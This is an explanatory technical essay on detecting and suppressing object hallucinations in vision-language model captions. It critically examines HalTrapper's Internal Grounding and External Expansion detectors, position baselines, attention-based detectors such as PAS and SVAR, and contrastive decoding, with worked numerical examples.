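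Language explains only some hallucinations. To sort hallucinations by cause, Chen and colleagues kept the caption and replaced the image with a blank gray one. If the model still predicted the object, they attributed the error to language. Other hallucinations disappeared without the image, which suggests that something in the picture, such as an ambiguous shape, had misled the model.

Completeness and co-occurrence are compatible explanations because they mostly answer different questions. A shortage of recognized objects could explain when a model starts to invent objects, and familiar associations could explain which ones it invents. If associations alone determined which objects a model invents, HalTrapper would not need to provoke it, because a table of objects that often appear together would give the same list of suspected objects. Provocation is worthwhile only if it also exposes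 errors that such a table would miss, such as mistaking a coat on a chair for a person. Zheng and colleagues compared their detection scores with measures of position, confidence and attention, but not with a table of this kind.

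## How does an induced hallucination become a warning about an ordinary answer?

HalTrapper has two detectors. Internal Grounding gets the model to add one more object to a finished caption, then looks for earlier objects with a similar attention map, without using the added object's name. External Expansion prompts the model to imagine objects outside the frame. An object that the model repeatedly names becomes suspect if the caption also mentions it.

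Both detectors depend on transfer from provoked to spontaneous hallucinations, but each requires a different similarity between the two. Internal Grounding can work if both draw on the image in a similar way, even when the objects differ. External Expansion works only if the model invents the same objects in both situations.

### Internal Grounding

The procedure has four steps:

1. The model captions the image as usual.
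2. The software replaces the marker that ends the caption with the words "There is also", and the model continues by naming another object.
3. The software computes the cosine similarity between the attention map of this induced object and the map of each object mentioned earlier.
4. It flags every earlier object whose similarity is above a threshold.

For the *i*-th object in the caption, the Internal Grounding score is

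$$\text{IG}_i = \text{sim}(A_{\text{ref}}, A_i)$$

where $A_{\text{ref}}$ is the map of the induced object and $A_i$ the map of the object being checked.

The end of the caption is a promising place to provoke a hallucination. Yue and colleagues found that a model becomes more likely to stop as its text covers more of what it can recognize in the image. By then it probably has few recognizable objects left to mention, and adding "There is also" forces it to mention another anyway.

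Suppose an image has four patches, the caption mentions a cat and a chair, and the model adds a cup when prompted to continue.

| Object | Attention on the four patches | Similarity to the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Cup (induced) | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | |
| Cat | 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.55 |
| Chair | 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.98 |

Multiplying the cat's weights by the cup's, patch by patch, and adding the products gives 0.25. The geometric lengths of the two lists are 0.5 for the cup and 0.906 for the cat, so their similarity is 0.25 / (0.5 × 0.906) = 0.55. The same calculation for the chair, whose weights have a length of 0.510, gives 0.98. With a threshold of 0.75, the detector flags the chair and passes the cat.

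Cosine similarity ignores the total amount of attention, so the score doesn't measure the share that goes to the image. If the model gave the image half as much attention while writing "chair", but in the same pattern, the score would still be 0.98.

The example also exposes a possible redundancy. When the induced object's attention is perfectly even over *n* patches, and each map's weights add up to 1, the score reduces to

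$$\text{IG}_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}\,\lVert A_i \rVert}$$

The induced object no longer affects the result, which depends only on how spread out the checked object's own attention is. A detector can measure that without provoking the model. *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) describes one that uses a dispersion score, and reports diffuse attention for hallucinated words and concentrated attention for correct ones. Provocation helps only if the induced object's map is uneven in an informative way, for instance because it highlights patches that the model attends to whenever it invents something. Comparing Internal Grounding with a plain measure of spread would show how much the induced object contributes.

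### When the added object is real

The model may continue with something that is in the picture. This is probably not rare, because LLaVA-1.5's captions mention only about 80% of the labeled objects, so there is often a real object left to add.

Suppose the model adds a real lamp, with weights of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.9. The cat now scores 0 and the chair 0.45, so the detector flags neither, even though the chair is invented. Zheng and colleagues consider the method robust to this case, since the maps of two real objects are usually dissimilar and the detector will rarely flag a real object by mistake. But a real reference object mainly makes the detector miss hallucinations that it would otherwise have caught.

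It can also cause a false alarm if two real objects share a region. If the model adds the cat's collar, with weights of 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0, the cat scores 0.99 and the detector flags it.

### Hallucinations with a focus

Internal Grounding assumes that the model has no particular region to attend to when it invents an object. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, dispute this for many hallucinations. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO images and found that its attention to the image peaked in layers 20 to 27 of 32. In those layers, real and hallucinated objects received about the same amount of attention. In the printed examples, attention also converges on specific regions for both real and hallucinated objects. One invented bowl corresponds to a round patch that looks like ceramic, and one invented phone to a dark, blurry rectangle.

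The researchers then masked the patches that had received the most attention and had the model describe the image again. About two thirds of the hallucinations disappeared, and the researchers attribute those to ambiguous visual evidence. The rest persisted, and the model's attention moved to other regions. The researchers attribute the remaining hallucinations to expectations from context, such as expecting a microwave in a kitchen.

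An invented bowl with a focused map would look like the cat in the four-patch example. Internal Grounding would miss the bowl unless the induced object happened to draw on the same patch.

The masking experiment may overstate how common such cases are. Any change to an image can change the caption, and many invented objects appear or disappear when only the prompt changes, so some hallucinations may have disappeared for reasons unrelated to the masked patch. The evidence that hallucinations have a focus also comes from individual pictures, since the statistical comparison measured the amount of attention rather than its focus. *Beyond the Global Scores* presents evidence against such a focus. Attention maps from different layers can look quite different, which may explain part of the disagreement.

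### External Expansion

A model that is simply asked to imagine what might be outside the frame can name objects that are already in the image. Zheng and colleagues' final prompt therefore asks for both an imagined object and a reason. The reason must briefly describe the image and mention all the visible objects related to the imagined one.

The software sends this prompt eight times per image, once for each side of the frame and once for each corner. An object gains a point for each direction in which the model imagines it and loses a point for each direction in which the model cites it as visible:

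$$\text{EE}_i = \sum_{d} \left[ \mathbb{1}(o_i \in I_d) - \mathbb{1}(o_i \in R_d) \right]$$

Here $I_d$ is the set of objects imagined in direction *d*, $R_d$ is the set of objects cited in the reason, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The detector flags objects that score above a threshold.

For the picture of the cat, eight answers might produce these counts:

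| Object | Times imagined | Times cited as visible | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Table | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Window | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Plant | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lamp | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Cat | 0 | 7 | −7 |

Zheng and colleagues set the threshold for LLaVA-1.5 at 1, and the detector flags objects that score above it, in this case the chair and the table. The caption mentions a chair, so that mention becomes suspect. It doesn't mention a table, so flagging the table has no effect on this caption.

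Each answer is supposed to name one imagined object, so the eight answers can name at most eight. An object needs at least two points to exceed LLaVA's threshold, so the detector can flag at most four objects per image. This limit leaves few places for objects that the model would invent only occasionally.

Zheng and colleagues call the prompt "reason-then-imagine" and expect the reasoning to guide the choice of object, but the format they print puts the imagined object before the reason. The model writes from left to right, so it has already named the object when it gives the reason. The reason therefore cannot influence that choice and can only supply the list of visible objects to subtract.

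That list comes from the same model that wrote the caption. If the model mistakes a round patch for a bowl, it may well list the bowl as visible in several answers, and the subtraction will not flag the bowl. External Expansion is therefore poorly suited to catching mistakes of perception, and better suited to catching objects that the model associates with a scene but does not identify in the image.

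Six printed examples show how much the imagined objects can differ from those in the caption. For a field with two horses, LLaVA-1.5's caption mentioned a car and a person. Internal Grounding flagged both, while External Expansion produced a boat. For a museum clock, Internal Grounding flagged a chair and a bottle from the caption, and External Expansion produced a horse. In the remaining examples, External Expansion produced a bird in one, a phone in another and nothing in the other two. None of its objects appeared in the original captions, so in these six cases it gave no warning about anything the model had written. Zheng and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate suppression, where they think a related object can still help, so they are not a fair sample of how well External Expansion works as a detector.

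### Detection results

The scores have to separate real from hallucinated objects in ordinary captions, so this task tests transfer directly. Zheng and colleagues compared the scores with four baselines that need no provocation. Two are the object's position in the caption and the model's top raw score for the word. The others are entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens, and the image attention ratio, the share of the model's attention that goes to the image.

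The top raw score and entropy measure confidence. Earlier work gives some support for using them, since Zhou and colleagues found that the model had given most hallucinated objects a low probability.

In the table, "caught" is the percentage of hallucinations that a score identifies at a 5% false positive rate.

| Score | LLaVA-1.5 AUROC | LLaVA-1.5 caught | MiniGPT-4 AUROC | MiniGPT-4 caught | Qwen-VL AUROC | Qwen-VL caught |
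|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 70.7 | 4.3 | 70.5 | 12.2 | 71.1 | 4.8 |
| Top raw score | 64.0 | 13.0 | 65.6 | 22.9 | 71.5 | 19.6 |
| Entropy | 67.7 | 16.6 | 65.5 | 22.1 | 70.7 | 23.3 |
| Image attention ratio | 44.9 | 6.0 | 64.3 | 7.7 | 57.3 | 6.8 |
| Internal Grounding | 82.3 | 43.3 | 76.6 | 34.0 | 76.2 | 33.3 |
| External Expansion | 77.5 | – | 60.5 | – | 81.3 | – |

Internal Grounding beats the best baseline on all three models, by 11.6 AUROC points on LLaVA-1.5, 6.1 on MiniGPT-4 and 4.7 on Qwen-VL. The advantage is clearer when few false alarms are allowed, especially on LLaVA-1.5, where it detects 43.3% of hallucinations, compared with 16.6% for entropy.

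External Expansion is less consistent. It has the highest AUROC on Qwen-VL and the second highest on LLaVA-1.5, but on MiniGPT-4 its AUROC of 60.5% is below all four baselines. Zheng and colleagues suggest the cause is MiniGPT-4's poor instruction following. That is plausible, because the External Expansion score depends on the model following a format and keeping imagined objects separate from visible ones, whereas Internal Grounding only requires the model to finish a sentence.

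There is no figure for External Expansion at a 5% false positive rate, probably because its scores are small whole numbers. Many objects therefore tie, and moving the threshold by one can change the false positive rate a lot. The gains in the table at this rate come from Internal Grounding, although Zheng and colleagues interpret them as evidence of External Expansion's potential.

It is also unclear how much of External Expansion's success comes from imagination. An object that the model neither imagines nor cites scores 0, and real objects that it cites score below 0. The detector could therefore rank many hallucinations above real objects even if the model imagined none of them. In that case, asking the model eight times what it can see might work about as well. Scoring the two halves of the formula separately would settle this.

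### Were the baselines strong enough?

The image attention ratio does worse than chance on LLaVA-1.5, which fits the finding by Wang and colleagues that real and hallucinated objects receive similar amounts of attention in the later layers. But the choice of layers seems to matter a lot. Chen and colleagues tested SVAR, a related measure that adds up the attention from a word to the image, and it had an AUROC of 81.1% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, although they found that it depends heavily on where the word appears. Internal Grounding may too.

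Several other detectors that Chen and colleagues tested also use only what the model computes while writing the caption. PAS, which adds up the attention from a word to earlier words of the caption, had an AUROC of 84.0% on the same model. Internal Confidence, which measures how well the object can be predicted from the image patches alone, had 78.6%. These figures come from a different set of captions and count only the first mention of each object, so they do not establish that PAS is better than Internal Grounding, but they show that an AUROC of around 80% is possible on this model without provoking hallucinations. Chen and colleagues left out methods that run the model more than once, so their study offers no independent test of HalTrapper.

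Wang and colleagues propose a detector that checks what is in the three patches that received the most attention. It translates each patch into a word with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate result. If none of the three words is close in meaning to the object in the caption, the detector flags the object. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it caught 80% of hallucinations, and 79% of the objects it flagged were hallucinated.

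Those numbers look far better than HalTrapper's, but the two tests are probably not comparable. F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of hallucinations caught), is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A simple uncertainty score had an F1 of 62% in the test by Wang and colleagues, while neither confidence score exceeded 37% on LLaVA-1.5 in the test by Zheng and colleagues. Because these baselines are similar, the large gap suggests that hallucinations made up a much larger share of the objects in the first test, which makes high precision easier to achieve.

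### What the warnings would look like in practice

Zheng and colleagues found that 14.6% of the objects LLaVA-1.5 mentioned in its ordinary captions were hallucinated. At that rate, 1,000 mentioned objects would include 146 invented ones and 854 real ones.

At a 5% false positive rate, Internal Grounding flags 5% of the 854 real objects, or about 43. It catches 43.3% of the 146 hallucinations, or about 63, and misses the other 83. About 60% of the 106 flagged objects are hallucinations, compared with 9.3% of the 894 unflagged objects.

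A warning therefore raises the chance that an object is invented from 14.6% to about 60%, which justifies a second look at the image but not automatically deleting the word. The absence of a warning is much less informative, since it lowers the chance only to 9.3%.

Zheng and colleagues also report F1 and accuracy at the threshold that gives the highest F1. If 14.6% of the objects in this test were hallucinated, those two figures determine how many objects each detector caught and wrongly flagged. They also give an idea of how External Expansion behaves in practice. Per 1,000 objects mentioned by LLaVA-1.5, the approximate counts are:

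| Detector and setting | Hallucinations caught | Hallucinations missed | Real objects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, 5% false positive rate | 24 | 122 | 43 |
| Internal Grounding, 5% false positive rate | 63 | 83 | 43 |
| Internal Grounding, highest F1 | 83 | 63 | 74 |
| External Expansion, highest F1 | 116 | 30 | 241 |

At this setting, External Expansion catches most hallucinations, but two out of three objects it flags are real. On MiniGPT-4, the same calculation implies it would flag more than half of all real objects.

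Accuracy alone is not very informative here. Internal Grounding's accuracy on LLaVA-1.5 is 86.3%, the highest in the comparison, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 85.4%. The counts at the highest F1 are also somewhat optimistic, because a user would have to choose the threshold before knowing which objects were hallucinated.

Chen and colleagues measured a higher hallucination rate, 25.1%, for LLaVA-1.5-7B. At that rate, about 74% of the same detector's warnings would be correct, but 17% of the objects it did not flag would be hallucinated.

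### Thresholds and scope

For suppression, HalTrapper combines the two lists, so an object is suspect if either detector flags it. The combined list catches at least as many hallucinations as either list alone, but it also includes every false alarm from both. The detection results cover each score separately, so they do not show how good the combined list is.

The thresholds for this step differ between models. For Internal Grounding, Zheng and colleagues used 0.85 on Qwen-VL and 0.75 on LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro. In the four-patch example, a book with weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 would score 0.83, so the detector would flag it on LLaVA-1.5 but not on Qwen-VL. For External Expansion, the threshold was 0 on MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL and 1 on the other three. With a threshold of 0, a single imagined mention is enough to flag an object that the model never cites as visible.

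HalTrapper requires no training, but anyone who wants to limit its false alarms to 5% on a new model needs captions from that model with each object labeled as real or invented. HalTrapper also has to generate the continuation and the eight imagined scenes for every new image, which is slow enough that Zheng and colleagues store the results for reuse.

Both detectors check only objects. If a caption calls a white cat black, the model is still likely to attend to the cat, so Internal Grounding has no basis for flagging the error. External Expansion would give the cat a low score because it is cited as visible. The same applies if the caption puts the cat on the wrong side of the chair. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not cover errors about attributes and relations, and that they tested it mainly on image captions.

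## Does the warning depend on the image or on where a word appears?

Hallucinated objects cluster near the end of a caption, so a detector could do well by treating late words as suspicious, regardless of the image. Such a detector would not need provoked errors, and it would give a real lamp and an invented lamp the same score if they appeared at the same point in the caption.

To test how far existing detectors work this way, Chen and colleagues had six models caption 5,000 COCO images and tested seven detectors. Two of them, entropy and negative log-likelihood, use only the model's output probabilities. Negative log-likelihood is high when the model gave its chosen word a low probability. The other five, Internal Confidence, GLSim, SVAR, PAS and Contextual Lens, use the model's internal state. Contextual Lens takes the highest similarity between a word's internal representation and that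 of any image patch.

### Position as a detector

The position score is the number of the token at which an object first appears. A second version divides this number by the length of the caption, so an object at token 60 of a 120-token caption scores 60 in the first version and 0.5 in the second. Neither version uses the image or the meaning of the words. The table compares the AUROC of both versions with that of the best of the seven detectors for each model. The last two rows come from a follow-up test on newer models.

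| Model | Position | Position divided by length | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.4 | 84.7 | 84.0 (PAS) |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 83.2 | 84.6 | 83.4 (PAS) |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 88.5 | 88.7 | 89.1 (PAS) |
| InternVL2-8B | 77.0 | 77.8 | 81.0 (SVAR) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.9 | 74.2 | 79.3 (SVAR) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 72.2 | 72.7 | 80.2 (GLSim) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 76.3 | 77.2 | 78.3 (PAS) |
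| Qwen3.5-9B | 78.3 | 78.3 | 79.7 (GLSim) |

On both LLaVA models, a word's position divided by length beats every detector. The results are slightly weaker on AUPRC. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, where chance is 25.1%, GLSim reaches 60.7%, compared with 59.8% for position divided by length and 54.7% for position alone.

Word position is strongest on the first three models, which all use Vicuna as their language model. It is clearly weaker than the best detector on InternVL2, Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, but the gap is smaller on the newer versions of InternVL and Qwen.

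The result also depends on the photographs. On Objects365, another annotated collection, position averaged 66.0% over the six main models, and GLSim averaged 71.4%. For Qwen3-VL, position was barely better than guessing (56.8%), while SVAR reached 71.5%. SVAR must therefore measure something besides position on that model.

### Moving a word without changing it

On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the scores of Contextual Lens, GLSim, SVAR and PAS all correlate strongly with position. Even a perfect detector would give late words higher scores on average, so the correlation alone proves little. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the position of individual objects and recalculated their scores.

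The experiment used objects mentioned in the fifth sentence of a caption or later. One version removed all the complete sentences before the object, which moved it close to the start but also removed the content of those sentences. To separate the two effects, the other version replaced each sentence with filler of similar length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." This removed most of the content but left the object roughly where it was. If a score falls by 1.0 when the sentences are removed and by 0.1 when they are replaced with filler, position accounts for about 90% of the fall.

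By this calculation, position accounted for about 20% of the fall for Contextual Lens, 67% for GLSim, 93% for SVAR and 98% for PAS. Internal Confidence did not change, because it uses only the representations of the image, which come before the caption in the sequence. Negative log-likelihood rose instead when the sentences were removed, probably because a word is harder to predict without the text before it.

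The percentages are rough because even the filler has some content. The dependence was weaker on Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4, although SVAR and PAS still showed it.

### The Prelim Attention Score

The result for PAS is less surprising in light of its formula. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, introduced the Prelim Attention Score, named after their term for the part of the caption that the model has already written. They suggest that a model sometimes stops relying on the image and infers the next object from its own earlier words. For an object at place *k* in the sequence, the score is

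$$s(k) = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j=m+1}^{k-1} A_h(k,j)$$

where *m* is the number of image and prompt tokens, *H* is the number of attention heads in the layer, and $A_h(k,j)$ is the weight that head *h* gives to token *j*. A high score means that much of the attention goes to the caption.

The sum gains a term with every token the model writes. Suppose the image and prompt take up 600 tokens and the model spreads its attention evenly over the whole sequence. An object mentioned after 20 caption tokens scores 20/620, or 3%, and one mentioned after 100 scores 100/700, or 14%. The score more than quadruples even though the model attends equally to every token.

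Real attention is not spread evenly, but other results from Hoang-Xuan and colleagues also suggest that the warning depends on position. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, PAS had an AUROC of 84.2%. In the same layer, low attention to the image was almost as good a warning (84.1%), as was low attention to the prompt (83.9%) or to the marker that opens the sequence (83.1%). The four shares of attention add up to 1, and only the caption grows as the model writes, so all four may reflect how much it has written. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues attribute the similar scores to the shares constraining each other. They compared PAS with five other detectors but not with position.

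PAS uses the weights in the first layer. Wang and colleagues found that in this layer, LLaVA-1.5-7B attends strongly to both image and text as it gathers context. The model focuses on particular regions of the image only in much later layers.

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues also tried to measure dependence on the image directly. They compared the model's prediction of a word with its average prediction when 80 other images replaced the real one. If the prediction hardly changes, the word probably didn't come from the image. The best of three such scores reached 76.6% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, well below PAS, but 88.1% on MiniGPT-4, where PAS reached 85.6%. They attribute the shortfall on LLaVA to noise in the average. PAS may also have done better on LLaVA because it benefits from a word's position, which the image comparison holds fixed by keeping the caption the same.

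### Replacing the image with a blank one

A detector that depends on the image should fail without it. Chen and colleagues kept each caption and its labels, replaced the image with a plain gray one, and recalculated the detectors' scores. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, negative log-likelihood, entropy and Internal Confidence dropped to chance or below. Contextual Lens and GLSim were slightly above chance. SVAR and PAS performed almost as well as before, although SVAR is supposed to measure attention to the image.

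However, removing the image did make SVAR worse on Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, and PAS worse on InternVL2, so the same formula can measure different things in different models. Newer models do not reliably fix the problem either, since SVAR was less sensitive to the image on Qwen3.5-9B than on Qwen3-VL.

The detectors' performance also depends on the cause of the error. On hallucinations that persist with the gray image, which Chen and colleagues attribute to language, all five internal detectors beat the two based on output probabilities by 12 to 24 points of AUPRC on LLaVA-1.5-13B. On the remaining errors, the internal detectors lost this advantage, and the output-based detectors beat some of them by up to 11 points. A provocation method would be most valuable if it caught these remaining errors, because the internal detectors, which need less computation, have no advantage there.

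### Smallest objects first

Chen and colleagues also tested the detectors with the prompt that asks for "the least obvious, smallest, or hardest-to-see elements" first, which makes hallucinations come earlier. A blind user who already knows what room they are in might make a similar request.

For fairness, the comparison included only objects that the model mentioned under both prompts. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, SVAR and PAS fell to near chance. Position did no better than the output-based detectors, and Internal Confidence, Contextual Lens and GLSim now beat SVAR and PAS. The drop was also large on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP but smaller on the three more recent models.

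A detector can score above 80% on ordinary captions and become nearly useless when a user changes the order of the description. Testing it on more ordinary captions would not reveal this. For example, when Chen and colleagues asked for the most obvious objects first, word position and the attention-based detectors did about as well as before.

### Combining position with other evidence

Position is still informative, and a good detector can use it alongside evidence from the image. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on labeled captions from 5,000 other images and added detectors to it in groups. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, AUPRC rose as follows:

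| Evidence available to the classifier | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Position | 51% |
| + SVAR and PAS | 53% |
| + Contextual Lens and GLSim | 61% |
| + Internal Confidence | 66% |
| + negative log-likelihood and entropy | 71% |

The full combination had an AUROC of 89%, against 83% for position alone. SVAR and PAS were among the best detectors when tested separately but added almost nothing, while the two weakest added five points, so how well a detector does alone is a poor guide to what it contributes. On Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4, however, SVAR and PAS improved substantially on position.

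HaloProbe, the detector by Zohrabi and colleagues, keeps the two kinds of evidence apart. One network learns from attention and confidence, using training data balanced so that position and the number of mentions no longer predict the answer. Another learns only from position and the number of mentions. If the first gives a probability *f* that an object is real and the second a probability *g*, the combined estimate is

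$$p = \frac{fg}{fg + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

If the internal evidence leans slightly toward a hallucination (*f* = 0.4), the estimated probability that the object is real still depends on where the word appears. Early in a caption, where nearly all objects are real (*g* = 0.95), it is 0.93. Late in the caption, where *g* = 0.6, it is 0.50. A user can see how much of the warning comes from the internal evidence and how much from the word's position.

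On LLaVA-1.5-7B, HaloProbe had an AUROC of 93.5%. In a separate test, Zohrabi and colleagues used it to choose or edit captions, and an average of 19.4% of the resulting captions still mentioned an absent object. The figure rose to 22.0% without the detailed attention data and to 36.1% without word position and number of mentions. Position and number of mentions therefore contributed more than the detailed attention data, even though HaloProbe was designed to resist the shortcut.

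### Does Internal Grounding measure closeness to the end?

Chen and colleagues did not test HalTrapper, so applying their objection to it is an inference. Internal Grounding compares each object's attention map with the map of an object the model is provoked into naming after the caption has ended. If the maps of late words resemble each other for reasons unrelated to hallucination, any object named late in the caption will look suspicious.

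The warning may depend on where a word appears. As captions get longer, LLaVA-1.5's remaining attention to the image tends to settle on the same few patches. Zohrabi and colleagues connect the surprisingly high attention of some hallucinated words to "attention sinks", tokens that attract much attention without necessarily supplying useful evidence.

Suppose an image has four patches, the fourth is an attention sink, and the induced object has attention weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. A real lamp occupies the first patch. If the model mentions the lamp early, with weights of 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, the lamp's similarity to the induced object is 0.15. If the model mentions it late, after half of the attention has moved to the sink, the weights are 0.45, 0.05, 0 and 0.5, and the similarity is 0.82. HalTrapper's threshold for LLaVA-1.5 is 0.75, so it would flag the lamp only when the model mentions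 it late.

The findings about SVAR and PAS do not necessarily apply to Internal Grounding, because those detectors add up amounts of attention, while Internal Grounding compares patterns. The pattern could depend on position much less than the amount does. Zheng and colleagues also tested a position score as a baseline, and Internal Grounding beat it on LLaVA-1.5 by 82.3% to 70.7%, with an even clearer lead when few false alarms were allowed. Internal Grounding therefore does more than reproduce this position score.

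### Two very different position baselines

The 70.7% figure is far below the 84.7% that Chen and colleagues found for the same 7-billion-parameter model. Both figures use position divided by caption length, so the way position was measured cannot explain the gap. Zheng and colleagues used 500 images in their main analyses, a tenth as many as Chen and colleagues, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a 14-point difference. The prompts were nearly the same, and when Chen and colleagues changed theirs slightly, the results for this model did not change.

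A better explanation is that Chen and colleagues scored only the first mention of each object, while Zheng and colleagues seem to have scored every mention. Zohrabi and colleagues found that models repeat real objects more often than invented ones. Some of these repeats come at the end of a caption. For example, one caption in Zheng and colleagues' paper mentions horses four times, then an invented car and an invented person, and ends with a sentence about the "combination of the horses, the lighthouse, and the ocean."

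Of these objects, COCO has labels for horses, cars and people. If only first mentions count, the invented car and person both come after the horses, so ranking by position separates real from invented objects perfectly. If every mention counts, the five real mentions and two invented ones form 10 pairs. The last mention of horses comes after both invented ones, so position ranks only 8 pairs correctly, and its AUROC is 80%. That real mention then gets the highest suspicion score in the caption, which would also explain why position caught so few hallucinations when few false alarms were allowed.

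The hallucination rates fit this explanation. LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated 25.1% of objects in the study that counted first mentions. Zohrabi and colleagues, who counted repeats, found less than 16%, and Zheng and colleagues report 14.6% for ordinary captions. The rate in their detection test also can't have been above about 22%, given the F1 and accuracy they report for Internal Grounding.

If this is right, Internal Grounding beat a weakened version of the position baseline. It might still beat the stronger one, because its own score could also rise if only first mentions counted. But part of its advantage may come from recognizing repeats. Zohrabi and colleagues found that models attend to the image less when they repeat an object than when they first mention it. If the pattern of attention changes too, the horses in the closing sentence could get a low score just because the caption had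 already mentioned them. That would improve the AUROC without helping a user decide whether a newly mentioned car is real.

### Matching positions

Zheng and colleagues also plotted where in the caption their method detected hallucinations and found that the distribution closely matched that of the actual hallucinations. They conclude that the method captures something about hallucination beyond the length of the text.

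A detector that used only position could produce the same match. Suppose a set of captions mentions 100 objects:

| Part of caption | Objects | Hallucinated | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle | 35 | 4 | 4 |
| End | 25 | 9 | 9 |

The detector flags the right number of objects in each part but picks them at random. The two distributions are therefore identical, even though on average only about 4 of the 15 flagged objects are hallucinations. A perfect detector would produce the same table, so the match doesn't show whether a detector identifies which objects are wrong or only where errors are common.

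### External Expansion and typical scenes

The objection about word position largely does not apply to External Expansion. It gets its list of objects from separate prompts about what lies outside the frame, and an object's score is the same wherever the caption mentions it. The method's good results on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL therefore cannot come from word position.

The warning may instead depend on the type of scene. A model that recognizes a kitchen can guess that there is a microwave nearby without using anything else in the picture. Such guesses can predict real errors, but if the warning relies on them, photographs of two different kitchens would produce much the same list of objects.

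To test this, a researcher could take the list that the model produces for one kitchen and use it to check the caption of another. If the borrowed list works as well as the original, the method depends on the type of scene rather than the specific image. A simpler version would give the model only the words "a kitchen" and ask it to imagine objects. Subtracting visible objects needs the same check, because a list of what the model sees in one kitchen should be less accurate for another.

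### Tests for Internal Grounding

Most of the tests by Chen and colleagues would work for Internal Grounding with small changes. The simplest is to score only first mentions and add Internal Grounding to a classifier that already uses position and number of mentions. If AUPRC does not rise, the provoked object adds nothing beyond those two features. Using the gray image would show whether the attention maps still separate real from invented objects when there is nothing to attend to. Asking for small objects first would show whether the method still works when the order changes.

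Removing earlier sentences brings an object closer to the start of the caption but doesn't change its distance from the provoked object. To test the effect of that distance, researchers would also have to insert neutral sentences between the end of the caption and the words "There is also". If similarity to the provoked object falls as they add more sentences, the score depends partly on distance.

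The most direct test would replace the provoked object with a different reference. The word "also" in the cue appears at almost the same position but names no object, so the researchers could use its attention map. Or they could complete the cue with an object that is in the picture. If either reference separates real from invented objects as well as the provoked one does, the method needs only a word late in the text, and the hallucination is unnecessary.

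## Does suppressing the flagged objects make ordinary captions more accurate?

After flagging objects, HalTrapper has the model caption the image again while discouraging it from mentioning them. This indirectly tests whether the objects a model invents under provocation are the same ones it invents in ordinary captions. If so, discouraging them should make those captions more accurate. An improvement would suggest that the objects are the same but not prove it, because captions can also improve for reasons unrelated to which objects were flagged.

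### Contrastive decoding

HalTrapper uses contrastive decoding, which calculates the scores for each new token twice, once with the normal input and once with an input that encourages errors. A word loses points if the second input raises its score:

$$s(w) = (1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{normal}}(w) - \alpha\,s_{\text{contrast}}(w)$$

The weight α sets the strength of the correction. Methods differ mainly in how they encourage errors. Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image, Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction, and Self-Introspective Decoding (SID) keeps only the least informative visual tokens. HalTrapper leaves the image and prompt unchanged and inserts its list of suspected objects right after the image.

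Suppose the list includes a TV, and the model is about to name an object on a shelf. With α = 1, the value that Zheng and colleagues use, the calculation is:

| Word | Normal score | Score with the list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2 × 2.0 − 1.9 = 2.1 |
| TV | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2 × 2.2 − 3.2 = 1.2 |

Without the correction, the model slightly prefers "TV". With it, "book" wins clearly.

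The penalty depends on how much the list raises a word's score, not on the score itself. If the picture clearly showed a TV, the normal score might be 6.0 and the score with the list 6.3. The penalty would lower the score to 5.7, still far above the score for "book". Wrongly flagging an object may therefore do little harm when the model already gives it a high score, which could explain why HalTrapper can work with an imprecise list.

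Subtraction can also give an absurd word the highest score. To prevent this, contrastive methods usually add a plausibility constraint, which excludes every word whose normal probability is less than a set fraction of the most likely word's probability. HalTrapper uses 10%. In the example, "book" is about 82% as likely as "TV" in the normal run, so it stays eligible.

### Fewer invented objects, at the same length

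Suppressing the flagged objects lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with at least one invented object from 52.2% to 41.6% under greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token. The share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 14.6% to 11.9%.

Zheng and colleagues also tested sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability, and beam search, which develops several candidate captions in parallel. The table gives the percentage of captions with an invented object, before and after suppression.

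| Model | Greedy | Sampling | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 52.2 → 41.6 | 58.6 → 48.6 | 55.6 → 45.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 39.6 → 28.6 | 37.2 → 29.0 | 38.8 → 37.6 |
| Qwen-VL | 43.4 → 38.6 | 44.8 → 42.4 | 41.4 → 34.2 |

All nine figures improved, but by different amounts. The percentages are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test on 500 images. With 500 images, a difference of up to about six points could arise by chance if the two sets of captions were independent samples. The margin is probably smaller here because both sets describe the same images. LLaVA's gains are clearly larger than six points, but the smallest gains for MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL could be due to chance.

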